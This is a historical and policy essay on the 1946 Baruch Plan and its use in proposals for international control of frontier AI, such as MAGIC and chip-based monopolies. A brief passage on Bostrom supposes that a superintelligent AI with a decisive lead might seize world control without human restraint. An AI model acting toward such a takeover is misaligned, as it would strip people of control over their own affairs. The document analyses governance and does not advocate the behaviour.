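# The Baruch Plan in the debate over international control of frontier AI

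## The American plans of 1946 and how they failed

On 14 June 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, a proposal for the international control of atomic energy, to the United Nations. A new international body would have owned or managed every activity that a country could use to make an atomic bomb. The United States, then the only country with such bombs, would have given them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union did not agree, the talks continued without result until 1949, and both countries built nuclear arsenals. Since 2017, writers on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) have drawn different lessons from this episode. Some want to copy the plan, either to develop advanced AI jointly or to control the chips it needs. Others take its failure as proof that nobody can negotiate such a scheme, or as a reason to prefer other precedents, such as the satellite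 organisation Intelsat and the physics laboratory CERN.

Their debate uses a few terms that the atomic planners did not have. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Compute means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI, and the calculation those chips perform. Internationalization means placing the ownership or operation of a technology under a body of several states, rather than having states agree to limit their own programmes. The American plans of 1946 proposed internationalization, which the planners chose only after closely examining agreed limits on national programmes.

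### Why inspection would not be enough

In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that they would share the basic science of atomic energy but withhold the industrial knowledge until safeguards existed. The Soviet Union joined them in December in calling for a UN commission, and on 24 January 1946 the General Assembly set up the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) without a dissenting vote. The founding text made the UNAEC answer to the Security Council in matters of security, which gave each of the five permanent members a veto. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, traces this clause to Soviet initiative.

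Washington needed something to propose there. Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his Under Secretary, and the committee passed the work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. The others were Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, and three industrial executives. They worked for about seven weeks and at first expected only to list some options with the strengths and limits of each. But in March they unanimously recommended a single plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

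The consultants began, as most people did in 1945, with the idea of a treaty to outlaw the bomb and inspectors to enforce it. Their first objection was that most of the work needed for atomic power is also needed for atomic bombs. A reactor that supplies heat also makes plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. If a treaty permits the reactor and forbids the bomb, an inspector has to find out what the operators intend to do with the plutonium, and other countries have to rely on a government's word.

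Inspection also faced practical objections. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, a factory that separates the fissionable isotope uranium 235 from ordinary uranium. These inspectors would have to check on people as well as meters and accounts, probably down to the whereabouts of students. The consultants doubted that able scientists would want such a job, and thought it might attract the sort of man who had once joined the prohibition squads. An inspector who does no research also falls behind the people he inspects, and he cannot look for a type of factory he has never heard of.

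They gave most weight to rivalry, though. As long as each country ran its own mines and reactors, each would suspect the others of preparing to break the treaty, and that suspicion would give it a reason to start a secret programme, even with better inspectors.

The consultants' solution was to change what counted as a violation. If only an international body may lawfully mine uranium or run reactors that make plutonium, a national mine or reactor of this kind breaks the rules from the day it opens, whatever its stated purpose. Inspectors would then only have to find prohibited mines and reactors, without judging intentions. This made inspection a much smaller job, which the international body's own engineers and geologists would do partly in the course of other work. The consultants suggested that if the body had no right of access to a suspicious site, it might take its evidence to the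 International Court and ask for entry.

This approach depended on there being relatively few places to watch. A bomb required uranium, and geologists believed that it occurred in high concentrations only under very special conditions. *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history from the Los Alamos laboratory (Summerscales, 2026), notes that by the 1950s uranium ore had proved more abundant than people had believed, and controlling the mines was no longer workable. The consultants had expected prospectors to find new sources, and sought only arrangements with a reasonable prospect of lasting "for the next decade or two".

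### What the Atomic Development Authority would own, run and license

The consultants called their international body the Atomic Development Authority. To decide what it alone should do, they divided bomb-making into three problems: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium 235 of the right quality, and turning that into a weapon. An activity was "dangerous" if it solved any one of these, or would do so after subtle alterations to the plant. Mining therefore counted as dangerous, even though it is not enough on its own to make a bomb.

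The Authority would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, survey the world for more, and run the mines and refineries. Thorium cannot sustain a chain reaction without uranium, but a reactor with enough uranium to start from can turn it into an explosive. The Authority would also own and operate the reactors that made plutonium and the plants that separated uranium 235, including installations like the American ones at Hanford and Oak Ridge. Although the plan was meant to get rid of the bomb, the Authority would do research on atomic explosives, and no one else would be allowed to. The consultants reasoned that if the Authority didn't know about new ways to make a bomb, it could not tell which activities were dangerous.

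Everything else would stay open to governments and private firms, much of it under licence. Barnard and colleagues considered it safe to use radioactive tracers in medicine and science, and to run small research reactors whose fuel was insignificant for bomb-making. Large power stations were a marginal case. The Authority would own their fuel and review their design, for instance to make sure that an operator could not secretly substitute uranium for the iron or lead. The consultants guessed that a government that diverted the fuel from one such station might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. But the fuel for these stations could only come from dangerous plants, which would generate power as a by-product, so about half of all atomic power would remain an international monopoly.

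The leased fuel was supposed to be safe because the Authority would first "denature" it by mixing in something that made it unusable for explosives but still usable for power. A country could reverse this, though only with a complex plant and considerable skill. Denaturing was a less certain safeguard than the plan's readers first supposed. Within two weeks of publication, it had raised enough questions that General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the bomb project, called the project's leading scientists together to examine it, according to a press release of 9 April (State Department, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946). The consultants had already said that the line between safe and dangerous would move, and they made redrawing it a standing task of the Authority.

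The consultants did not think the Authority could defend its plants if a government tried to seize them, and they expected any United Nations guard to be little more than a token. Instead, they relied on the charter to spread plants and stockpiles among the nations, so that if one country seized those within its borders, the others would have similar facilities available and need not fall behind. The seizure would also serve as a warning, early enough for the others to act.

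### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier and adviser to earlier presidents, to speak for the United States in the UNAEC. Baruch kept most of the consultants' scheme but loosened it slightly on ownership. His Authority was to have "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, and the form of control over ore could vary with the deposit. His large addition was punishment. In his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he asked for penalties "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible" for five offences: illegally possessing a bomb, illegally possessing material fit for one, seizing the Authority's plants, wilfully interfering with its work, and running dangerous projects without its licence.

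Penalties of this kind raised the question of the veto. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five great powers could block action against itself or a friend. Baruch said he was concerned with the veto only as it affected atomic energy, where he wanted no veto to protect a state that had broken its agreement. He argued that the Security Council would have little time for debate. Once the Authority had built plants in several countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb within twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. According to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, the delegates received the speech warmly but then privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

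The clause may not have added much protection, since no UN vote could have forced a great power to submit to punishment. The consultants had relied on warning time and on spreading out the plants, neither of which required the Soviet Union to give up its veto. Baruch thought no one would trust a treaty without sanctions, and he could point to earlier pacts that had relied on renunciation alone and failed.

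### When the United States would give up its bombs

Neither American document set a date. The consultants expected control to begin with raw materials, go on to production plants and reach explosives last. Once the plan was in full operation, no nation would legally own atomic weapons, but that was some years off. In the letter that accompanied the report, Acheson's committee wrote that the plan required the United States to stop making bombs "at some stage", and it left the choice of stage to the American government and its constitutional processes.

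Baruch was a little more definite. Once the nations had agreed on an adequate system of control, put it "into effective operation" and set up punishments for violations, the manufacture of bombs would stop and the United States would dispose of its existing ones under the terms of the treaty. The Authority would also then receive full information on how to produce atomic energy. The charter was to fix the stages, or at least how to move from one to the next.

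The order of these steps mattered a great deal to the Soviet Union. The Authority's first major task was to find and control uranium, and its geologists needed access to Soviet territory to do this. The United States would still have its bombs during this work and for some time after. The consultants had seen that the order might decide whether other countries accepted the plan, and they treated it as a matter for negotiation, separate from whether the plan would work.

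### The Soviet counterproposal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied on 19 June 1946 with a draft treaty that reversed the order by banning the bomb first (Gromyko, 1946, *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*). According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from that month, the signatories would outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months, and pass laws within six months to punish violations severely. Any country could sign, whether or not it belonged to the United Nations.

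Since only the United States had stocks to destroy, it alone would have disarmed, before any system existed to show that others were not building bombs. The consultants had examined and rejected a similar arrangement, a pledge resting on good faith. Gromyko told a committee of the UNAEC in July that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated and that the only guarantee of control was cooperation among nations. N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* also reports that he denied Moscow wanted violators to face only their own national courts, saying the Security Council could impose sanctions. The Soviet Union would have kept its veto over those sanctions.

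The Soviet position shifted somewhat in the autumn. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, cabled Stalin to suggest adding international control, set up through the Security Council, to the Soviet disarmament proposal (the cable is in Digital Archive's collection of Soviet documents, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*). This would still have left the dangerous plants in national hands.

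### From the vote to the deadlock

On 30 December 1946, ten of the UNAEC's twelve members approved a report that followed Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Some histories date the vote to 31 December, possibly because the chairman's covering letter to the UN Security Council bears that date. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, the Soviet Union abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb, and the plan was a dead letter by early 1947.

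The vote was not binding, because the UNAEC could only make recommendations. The Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto, reached no decision and sent the question back to the Commission in March 1947. A second report in September also failed to produce a decision. In the third report, in May 1948, the negotiators admitted that they had reached a stalemate. The United States, backed by a majority of the Commission, then proposed suspending the work, and the delegate of Soviet Ukraine objected in the Security Council. The General Assembly pressed for the talks to continue, and by Wu's chronology they went on until November 1949.

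The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and Truman told the public on 23 September. The test ended the American monopoly under which Baruch had negotiated. The General Assembly dissolved the UNAEC in January 1952 and moved its work to a new Disarmament Commission.

Part of the idea survived in a much reduced form. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an international agency to promote peaceful uses of the atom, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was created in 1957. Summerscales calls it a weaker version of the Authority, because the Authority was to own nuclear materials, whereas the IAEA mainly regulates and oversees what states do with theirs. The IAEA largely inspects national programmes, an approach the consultants had thought hopeless. Its role grew under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT).

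Historians disagree on whether agreement was ever possible. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes, including mutual mistrust and conflicting interests around the world, would have been enough to produce it. In their account, the American administration had given up whatever hope it had by mid-1946. Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, blames both sides. Stalin would not accept limits on Soviet sovereignty that might lock in the American lead, even briefly, and a growing number of senior Americans thought they could keep the monopoly. One of them, Groves, thought the Soviets would need another one to two decades to build a bomb. Wu puts more of the blame on how Washington negotiated, saying it relied too heavily on a technical plan and paid too little attention to what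 the Soviet Union required. Evidence on the Soviet side is thinner. The Digital Archive collection's editors conclude that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable.

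## How the atomic precedent entered writing on AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the Baruch Plan in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what might happen if someone built AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. He did so without proposing a treaty, in a chapter on whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to dominate the world and what it would then do. Bostrom calls such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage". The leader might use it to suppress its rivals and form a "singleton", his word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

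### Two ways to use a monopoly

Bostrom's historical comparison, which he called only "vaguely analogous", was with the years when the United States alone had the bomb. He thought the country may have had a decisive military advantage then, or could have built one, and he described two ways it might have used this to create a singleton. It could have threatened a nuclear first strike, and carried one out if necessary, to destroy the industry behind any rival bomb programme. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann were among those who argued for this. Alternatively, it could have used its arsenal as a bargaining chip to negotiate a strong international government, a United Nations without vetoes that alone held nuclear weapons and could stop any country from developing its own.

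Bostrom treats the Baruch Plan as a version of the second, more benign course. He writes that Stalin rejected the plan because he saw that other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies. Bostrom says only that this course might have had a chance of working, while Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine article that sets out the same two options, gives it "a fair chance of success".

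Bostrom used the American atomic monopoly mainly as a contrast with what a superintelligent AI might do. The United States didn't create a singleton by either route. People and governments hold back from such steps for reasons such as a dislike of large gambles, moral limits, and frequent uncertainty about where a drastic step would lead. Bostrom thought that a superintelligent AI with a similar lead might not hold back for the same reasons.

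Bostrom was cautious about joint development of AI. Countries had worked together on the International Space Station and other scientific projects, but mostly to share the cost. If a technology mattered enormously for security, a country that thought it could succeed alone would be tempted to try, and others might join a shared project only to use its results in a secret one at home. He cited the 1986 Reykjavik summit, where President Reagan offered to share American missile defence technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev thought the offer was a ruse, because the Americans would not share even their milking technology. Bostrom concluded that countries might need a close and trusting relationship, which the United States and the Soviet Union did not have in 1946, before they could collaborate on such a technology.

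### From radical options to a history of the episode

Three years later, Allen and Chan's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, compared how the American government had managed nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology, and drew lessons for AI. Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites the report for the point that a transformative technology can briefly make ambitious proposals politically possible, even if most of these fail. Allen and Chan's own policy goals were more conventional and included preserving American leadership. A plan like Baruch's would have given up much of that leadership, so they could take the radical options of the 1940s seriously without recommending them for AI.

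Zaidi and Dafoe examined the episode in far more detail in a March 2021 working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They thank Bostrom, among others, for his input. They asked whether powerful people, faced with a technology that could destroy civilisation, would put aside their narrow interests and cooperate. They reviewed the years 1944 to 1951, relying mostly on published histories, above all Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*, and on some documents from the time. They chose atomic energy because it is a rare case of influential people seriously considering giving up their own country's monopoly on a technology. They thought the international control of aviation might be the next best comparison.

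Zaidi and Dafoe found that proposals which would normally look naive can become official policy. This is more likely when the technology is spectacularly disruptive and people feel that ordinary politics has failed. Both conditions held in 1945 and 1946, when many people had just lived through a terrible war and expected the next major one to destroy whole cities. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report asked more of governments than the United Nations Charter did, and no other weapon of the 1940s attracted proposals of this kind. Zaidi and Dafoe call it amazing that the debate got as far as it did.

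Support for international control was broad but weak, and some of it was cynical. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, advised in December 1944 that the Soviet Union should get atomic information only in return for something substantial, such as a more liberal government at home. By July 1945 he wanted the United States to force such changes before cooperating. In September he dropped the condition and proposed a covenant under which the Soviet Union would not build a bomb, and the West would share peaceful uses of atomic energy and agree not to use its own bombs. Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic diplomacy inside the State Department. Other officials hoped to please the public by negotiating, and to blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed. Baruch and his associates thought their plan was the best the United States could offer, and preferred no agreement to a weaker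 one because they expected the American lead to last for decades.

Zaidi and Dafoe still think such people are worth having in a coalition because they are often powerful, but warn that their support is fickle. They also suggest looking for officials close to retirement, who may be more willing to back idealistic policies. The evidence for this is thin, consisting of Stimson, who argued for international control just before he retired, and Byrnes, who in fact remained Secretary of State until January 1947.

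### Secrecy, public opinion and the scientists

The working paper's most worrying findings are about secrecy. General Groves believed the Soviet Union was up to two decades away from a bomb, partly because of a secret American effort to buy up the world's uranium. He would not discuss that effort, so few people could check his reasoning. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had run much of the wartime science, had advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but secrecy rules stopped them from arguing the point properly within the government. President Truman accepted Groves's view.

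Secrecy misled the armed forces too. In January 1946 American planners assumed they would need 196 bombs for an attack on 17 Soviet cities, half of them in reserve. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that secrecy harms trust between countries and deliberation within a government, because the people who control information can win arguments by pointing to what their opponents don't know. But they add that leaders sometimes need secrecy to make a conciliatory offer that a hostile public would punish them for.

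Public opinion mattered because politicians followed it closely, but it was confused and easy to manipulate. In surveys from September 1945, about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, while 90% thought the country could not keep it for long. Scientists explained that there was no single secret to steal, since the basic physics was already public, but they changed few minds. News of Soviet spies in February 1946, which Groves may have leaked, then turned many people against international control. By October 1947, about 60% of the public wrongly thought the Soviet Union was already making bombs in quantity, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that Groves was about as wrong in the opposite direction.

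Scientists had great influence for a time. Oppenheimer taught the other consultants how atomic energy worked and drafted most of their report, which they could not have written without him. He also led them astray by suggesting that they denature the reactor fuel, which never worked as he hoped. Politicians outmanoeuvred the scientists. The spy reports and Baruch's appointment caught the scientists unprepared, because they were not among the few people around Truman who made the decisions. They also spent much of 1946 lobbying over whether civilians or soldiers should run atomic energy at home, which left them less time for the international plan. Zaidi and Dafoe advise technical experts today to learn how politics works and find allies, even if they do less research as a result.

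The working paper points to a conflict between inspection and security. Any system open enough to reassure the United States would have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its survival. The paper doesn't claim that wiser politics would have saved the plan. It also considers the violent option that Bostrom had described. Several American generals and writers argued for a preventive war, but the public was tired of fighting and planners did not know where the Soviet atomic plants were. At the end of 1947 the United States had only 13 bombs. This weakens Bostrom's suggestion that the country already held a decisive advantage, although he allowed that it might have had to build one up first.

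### What a single case can support

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the period amounts to roughly one observation. A single large shock might have produced a different outcome, so the talks' failure is weaker evidence than it seems. They recommend studying the many smaller events within the period, such as how officials formed beliefs, reacted to news and changed their minds. Their findings on secrecy fit this advice quite well, since they link particular mistakes to particular gaps in what people knew.

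The Soviet evidence is thin, so they mostly describe how the American government behaved, which limits what their account can show about whether two rivals could agree. They also list many differences between AI and atomic energy, including that private companies lead AI development, the science is more open, and no event like Hiroshima has made the danger plain. They conclude that no historical episode offers "a clean analogy" for AI.

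### A review of 43 works

By 2025 enough had been written on AI and nuclear technology for Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, to review it systematically. She searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language papers and reports, then followed up their references. Her review covers 43 works that are mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory, that made no recommendations for AI, or that only proposed extending existing law to military AI.

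She sorted them into four problem areas. Some works study the early years of a transformative technology, and these include most of the discussion of 1946. Others deal with international security and strategy, such as how a race between rivals affects safety. A third group looks for models for international institutions and agreements, often in the IAEA. The newest group covers domestic safety regulation and borrows from the licensing of nuclear power stations and from accident liability law.

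Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear weapons can be useful, while accepting the differences that lead critics to say the two are often too different to compare. AI is a general-purpose technology that runs on software, and private firms build most of it. In Hatz's view, the comparison supplies concepts, as when Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) adapted mutual assured destruction to describe rivals who deter each other from a bid for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it. It also offers cautionary lessons about what is unlikely to work, and it widens the range of policies people are willing to discuss, because serious people once proposed equally radical ones.

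Her argument is convincing for concepts and imagination, where a loose resemblance may be enough, and less convincing for some of the cautionary lessons. Differences between the technologies do help explain why an inspection system that worked for uranium might fail for software. But the collapse of the Baruch Plan is evidence against a similar plan for AI only if the causes of that collapse are present again, which requires the two situations to be fairly similar. Her selection of works also favours the analogy somewhat, since someone who thought it useless would have had little reason to write a paper that qualified.

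Hatz also noticed that earlier studies often looked at the 1940s, when people were first discovering the danger, while more recent ones tend to draw on the IAEA, the NPT and arms control treaties. She suggests that AI's rapid development may be the reason, and worries that the most relevant comparison could change faster than researchers can publish. Ideas about what governments could control also changed. In 2014 Bostrom thought AI research would be hard to monitor because it needed only a personal computer. Ten years later, many proposals centred on advanced chips, which are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so the control of nuclear materials became a more natural comparison. The move away from the 1940s is only a tendency, and some works from 2024 and 2025 looked back to 1946.

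### Four uses of 1946

These writers use the American plans for different purposes. Some treat them as a template. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024), as Hatz describes their work, revive the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control and argue that new technologies may need institutions of similar scope, which for AI could include an international monopoly. They admit that this would require states to give up a good deal of sovereignty and that no modern institution comes close to such a role. Anyone who uses the 1946 plans as a template has to show that the design could have worked and would suit AI.

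Using the plans to justify discussing radical ideas requires much less historical support. Allen and Chan, for example, rely only on the well-documented fact that the American government once took such options seriously. This fact is a good reason to consider a proposal, but it provides very little evidence about whether governments would accept it or whether it would work.

Other writers treat the episode as a warning. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), at the research institute RAND, hold that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and they expect rivals to distrust any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead. This warning depends on why the talks failed, which historians still dispute. Zaidi and Dafoe can be read as both warning about proposals for international control and justifying them, because they describe how support for such control arose and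 how it fell apart.

Some activists have named their campaigns after the plan. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, for example, wants a global treaty on AI. People who know the history can tell from the name how ambitious the group's aim is, but it also reminds them of a negotiation that failed.

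## Proposals for one international body that alone may build AGI

Several writers have proposed giving one international body a monopoly on developing the most powerful AI systems. The Atomic Development Authority would have held such a monopoly over dangerous atomic work. Some of the AI proposals cite the 1946 plans, while others have a similar design but do not mention them.

Supporters of a single developer argue that an AI system could become dangerous during training, so inspectors who examine only finished systems could arrive too late. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis note in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) that countries regulate biological weapons without waiting for someone to build them. Competition adds to the danger, because a developer that stops to make its system safer may lose to one that carries on. A body with no competitors could stop for as long as it needed.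 It could also offer poorer countries a share in a technology they have little hope of building alone, which would give them a reason to support a ban on AGI development elsewhere.

Another argument, which may appeal even to people who don't much trust international bodies, is that a monopoly on advanced AI may emerge anyway, so governments would do better to agree on its rules beforehand. Training a frontier system costs a great deal and running it costs little, so a few large developers may push out the rest, and a developer whose AI speeds up its own research could pull further ahead. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, think one company or country might end up with a monopoly in this way, and they see no reason to expect it to be as restrained as the United States was when it alone had the atomic bomb. But when they wrote,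 rivals could often copy an AI advance within months, so the concentration this argument depends on had not yet happened.

### MAGIC: one laboratory and a ban on the rest

Hausenloy and colleagues propose a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which a treaty would create. The United States and China could champion the treaty with a first group of supporters, but they would have to promise early and credibly that every other country could join. Many countries would join the ban on AGI development elsewhere, but only a few would take part in the most advanced research, because wide access makes secrets harder to keep. The consortium would choose researchers for their expertise, check them for security risks and conflicts of interest, and try to draw them from as many countries as possible.

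Everyone outside the consortium would have to stop advanced development. Members would prohibit any training run above a set amount of compute, and Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total for a training run is a common measure of a model's size. Governments would order cloud-computing companies, which almost all AI developers rely on, to block larger runs. These companies already track large jobs for business purposes, so the proposal does not call for a new domestic monitoring system. Members would check each other's enforcement and bar countries that stayed outside or broke the rules from buying advanced chips, their designs or the equipment to make them.

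In one version of the scheme, national regulators would closely monitor and audit training runs above a lower threshold and, by default, prohibit those above a higher one.

Hausenloy and colleagues admit that the limit would have to fall over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite research on computer vision in which the compute requirement halved every six months. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take about 10²¹ FLOP five years later. The ban would then have to cover many more machines and owners, and would probably start to interfere with ordinary computing.

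MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, a leading 2023 model from OpenAI, and try to build equally capable ones that it could prove safe. It would move on to stronger models slowly, and only after succeeding. If it couldn't prove a model safe, it would stop building and wait. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little evidence for such safer designs so far, and that research on them could be slow. They also warn that if a method for getting the same ability from a smaller model leaked, it might make the largest existing models much stronger. MAGIC would therefore vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries.

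The laboratory would be among the most secure places on Earth. Its computers would not be connected to the internet, and its scientists would work in separate compartments under constant background checks. They could go to prison for revealing secrets and could not do similar work after they left. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral site such as Singapore. They cite the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. They say it stayed secret from 1942 to 1946 although 130,000 people worked on it. This is a poor example, because the American government announced the project's purpose in August 1945, after Hiroshima, and by then Soviet spies had passed on important parts of its work.

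Narrow AI, meaning systems for a single field such as medical imaging or fraud detection, would remain legal everywhere. Hausenloy and colleagues consider these systems largely controllable because people supervise what they do. But the ban depends on the size of a training run, regardless of its purpose, so it would cover a very large model for one scientific task but not a small general-purpose model. It therefore separates narrow from general AI only as long as general abilities require a lot of compute.

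MAGIC's own first products would also be narrow. Hausenloy and colleagues expect scientific advances like AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and perhaps cures for diseases. After checking these for risks, the consortium could give them to every member, since sharing the information costs almost nothing. General-purpose systems would come later, if MAGIC judged them safe, and might automate a large part of the economy. The proposal calls for an equitable distribution of these gains but gives no formula for the shares or for the votes that would decide them. Members could share a cure without anyone losing by it, but they would find it much harder to agree on who controls systems that replace so much labour.

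Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether governments would accept their proposal or what laws a ban would need. They sketch only a possible route, in which the United States and a few other countries that host most advanced development would each impose a national moratorium, and a treaty would later build on these. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), proposes a general convention with separate protocols for particular problems, which might let countries settle some questions before others.

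*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points to a law that might be used for the American moratorium, the Defense Production Act, which gives the president some control over the distribution of supplies essential to national defence. If a government project took up the computing resources needed for frontier training runs, private companies could no longer do them, even without a formal ban or nationalization. Experts disagree about whether the Act would allow this without the support of Congress or the courts. The paper is also about a national project, so a government that gained a monopoly this way would still have to decide to hand it over to an international body.

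### Ruling out the alternatives

Emery-Xu and colleagues come to the idea of a monopoly by looking for faults in the alternatives. They write about transformative AI, which they define as AI that rapidly and irreversibly changes an existing area of society or the economy. This is a wider category than AGI. They think people would break professional norms when doing so brought great profit or power. National rules would work better, but a country that restrained its own developers might fall behind one that didn't. They conclude that controlling military uses of AI requires some arrangement between states, unless a single country or company comes to dominate.

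The easiest arrangement would follow the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Emery-Xu and colleagues call it NPT+ and consider it the only international option with a strong precedent. A small group of leading powers would keep the technology, prevent its spread and agree on norms for its use. In return, the excluded countries would get some of the benefits, perhaps by using AI systems over the internet without possessing them. The arrangement suits powerful states because it preserves their lead and doesn't open their laboratories to inspectors. Tracking goods that cross borders is also less intrusive than watching what happens inside a country.

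NPT+ does less to limit competition within the club. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a nuclear attack, another warhead added little to their security, so they could agree on limits. The advantage from building better AI may not level off in this way. If a somewhat better system always brings an advantage, members will keep taking risks to build it, and having fewer competitors will only delay an accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not claim to know whether the risks will level off. They add that the scheme would be difficult or impossible to set up if the chips that run ordinary economies can also produce dangerous AI, because excluded countries would then have to give up too much.

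The next option, Verifiable Limits, would restrict the leading powers as well. States would cap development and check each other's compliance, or an international agency would do the checking and could refuse permission for large training runs. This would address the race among those powers, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers accepting such limits on a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. The powers that gave up biological weapons in 1972 had nuclear weapons, which were more useful, and the Soviet Union still broke the treaty. The American–Soviet treaty on missile defence limited systems that did not yet work well, and the United States withdrew when such systems began to look practical.

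The article's closing list of treaties includes the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the leading naval powers limited their battleships. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not discuss this treaty, and it seems harder to reconcile with their claim. But it may not be a close precedent for AI, because battleships take years to build and are difficult to hide.

They also doubt that inspectors could detect cheating in time for other states to stop it. Some AI capabilities, especially those for cyberattacks, lose much of their value once a rival has examined them, so states have a reason to keep inspectors out. A country with a large lead would be reluctant to give it up. Limits might even make a race more dangerous by keeping several competitors close together, each near a breakthrough and tempted to cheat.

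In proposing MAGIC, Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, as evidence that states can give up a dangerous technology together. But industry had a safer replacement for those chemicals, whereas MAGIC would have to invent a safer kind of AI system that could do the same work.

### How Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Acheson–Lilienthal Report

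Emery-Xu and colleagues draw directly on the Acheson–Lilienthal Report when they discuss International Monopoly. They quote its unanimous conclusion that a system of inspection offered "no prospect of security", and they stress that the report's consultants blamed national rivalry as well as technical problems. They also share the consultants' worry that a regime that tries to separate acceptable from unacceptable uses will break down in disputes.

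The consultants had proposed to solve this by putting uranium and thorium under international control. For AI, the equivalent might be to control the supply chains for advanced chips, record where the chips go and perhaps keep training methods secret. If no country has enough chips for a dangerous training run, nobody needs to inspect its data centres to find out what kind of run is under way. Many people could still write code and analyse data, as long as nobody could create transformative AI without the monopoly. Chips would still have to be tracked, but inspectors would need to know less about how they are used than under Verifiable Limits.

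Emery-Xu and colleagues trace the idea back to the physicist Niels Bohr, who wanted the United States and Britain to trade their atomic knowledge for an "open world". He thought countries would suspect each other less if they had no secrets. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider full openness too dangerous for advanced AI, since a single malicious person might use it to cause enormous damage, and they want the monopoly to keep some of Bohr's idealism without full openness. The monopoly would then have the drawbacks of secrecy that Zaidi and Dafoe identified in their study of the 1940s.

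Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that a monopoly might erode national sovereignty. Each state would give an international body some responsibility for its security, and would want to know whether a rival could cheat. Developing countries would hesitate to trust richer ones with so much power. The great powers might refuse altogether. The Acheson–Lilienthal proposal failed, and Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that an updated version might fail too.

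Their process of elimination therefore leaves no clear winner. They call NPT+ the most feasible option but think it is too early to know which option would work best. The lack of precedent that counts against Verifiable Limits also counts against a monopoly, perhaps more heavily, because the same powers would have to give up more. Their best answer is that AI may tend to become concentrated in a way that nuclear technology did not, so a monopoly could partly develop on its own. They also recommend steps that would help under any option, such as better ways to track advanced chips.

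Other writers would limit development to fewer organizations without making the developer fully international. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes national regulation, an international agency, an agreement on chips, and a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would conduct the frontier training runs. The philosopher William MacAskill has also proposed a US-led project. Such a project requires less of the United States than MAGIC does, but gives China much less reason to accept it.

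### The research body and tribunal in *A Narrow Path*

A year later, Andrea Miotti, one of MAGIC's three proposers, published *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024), which sets out a three-phase plan to address the risk that AI causes human extinction. In the first phase, countries would immediately pass laws and set up institutions to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, international institutions would keep these restrictions from collapsing under rivalry between states or secret development. People would work on the scientific foundations for transformative AI under human control only in the third phase.

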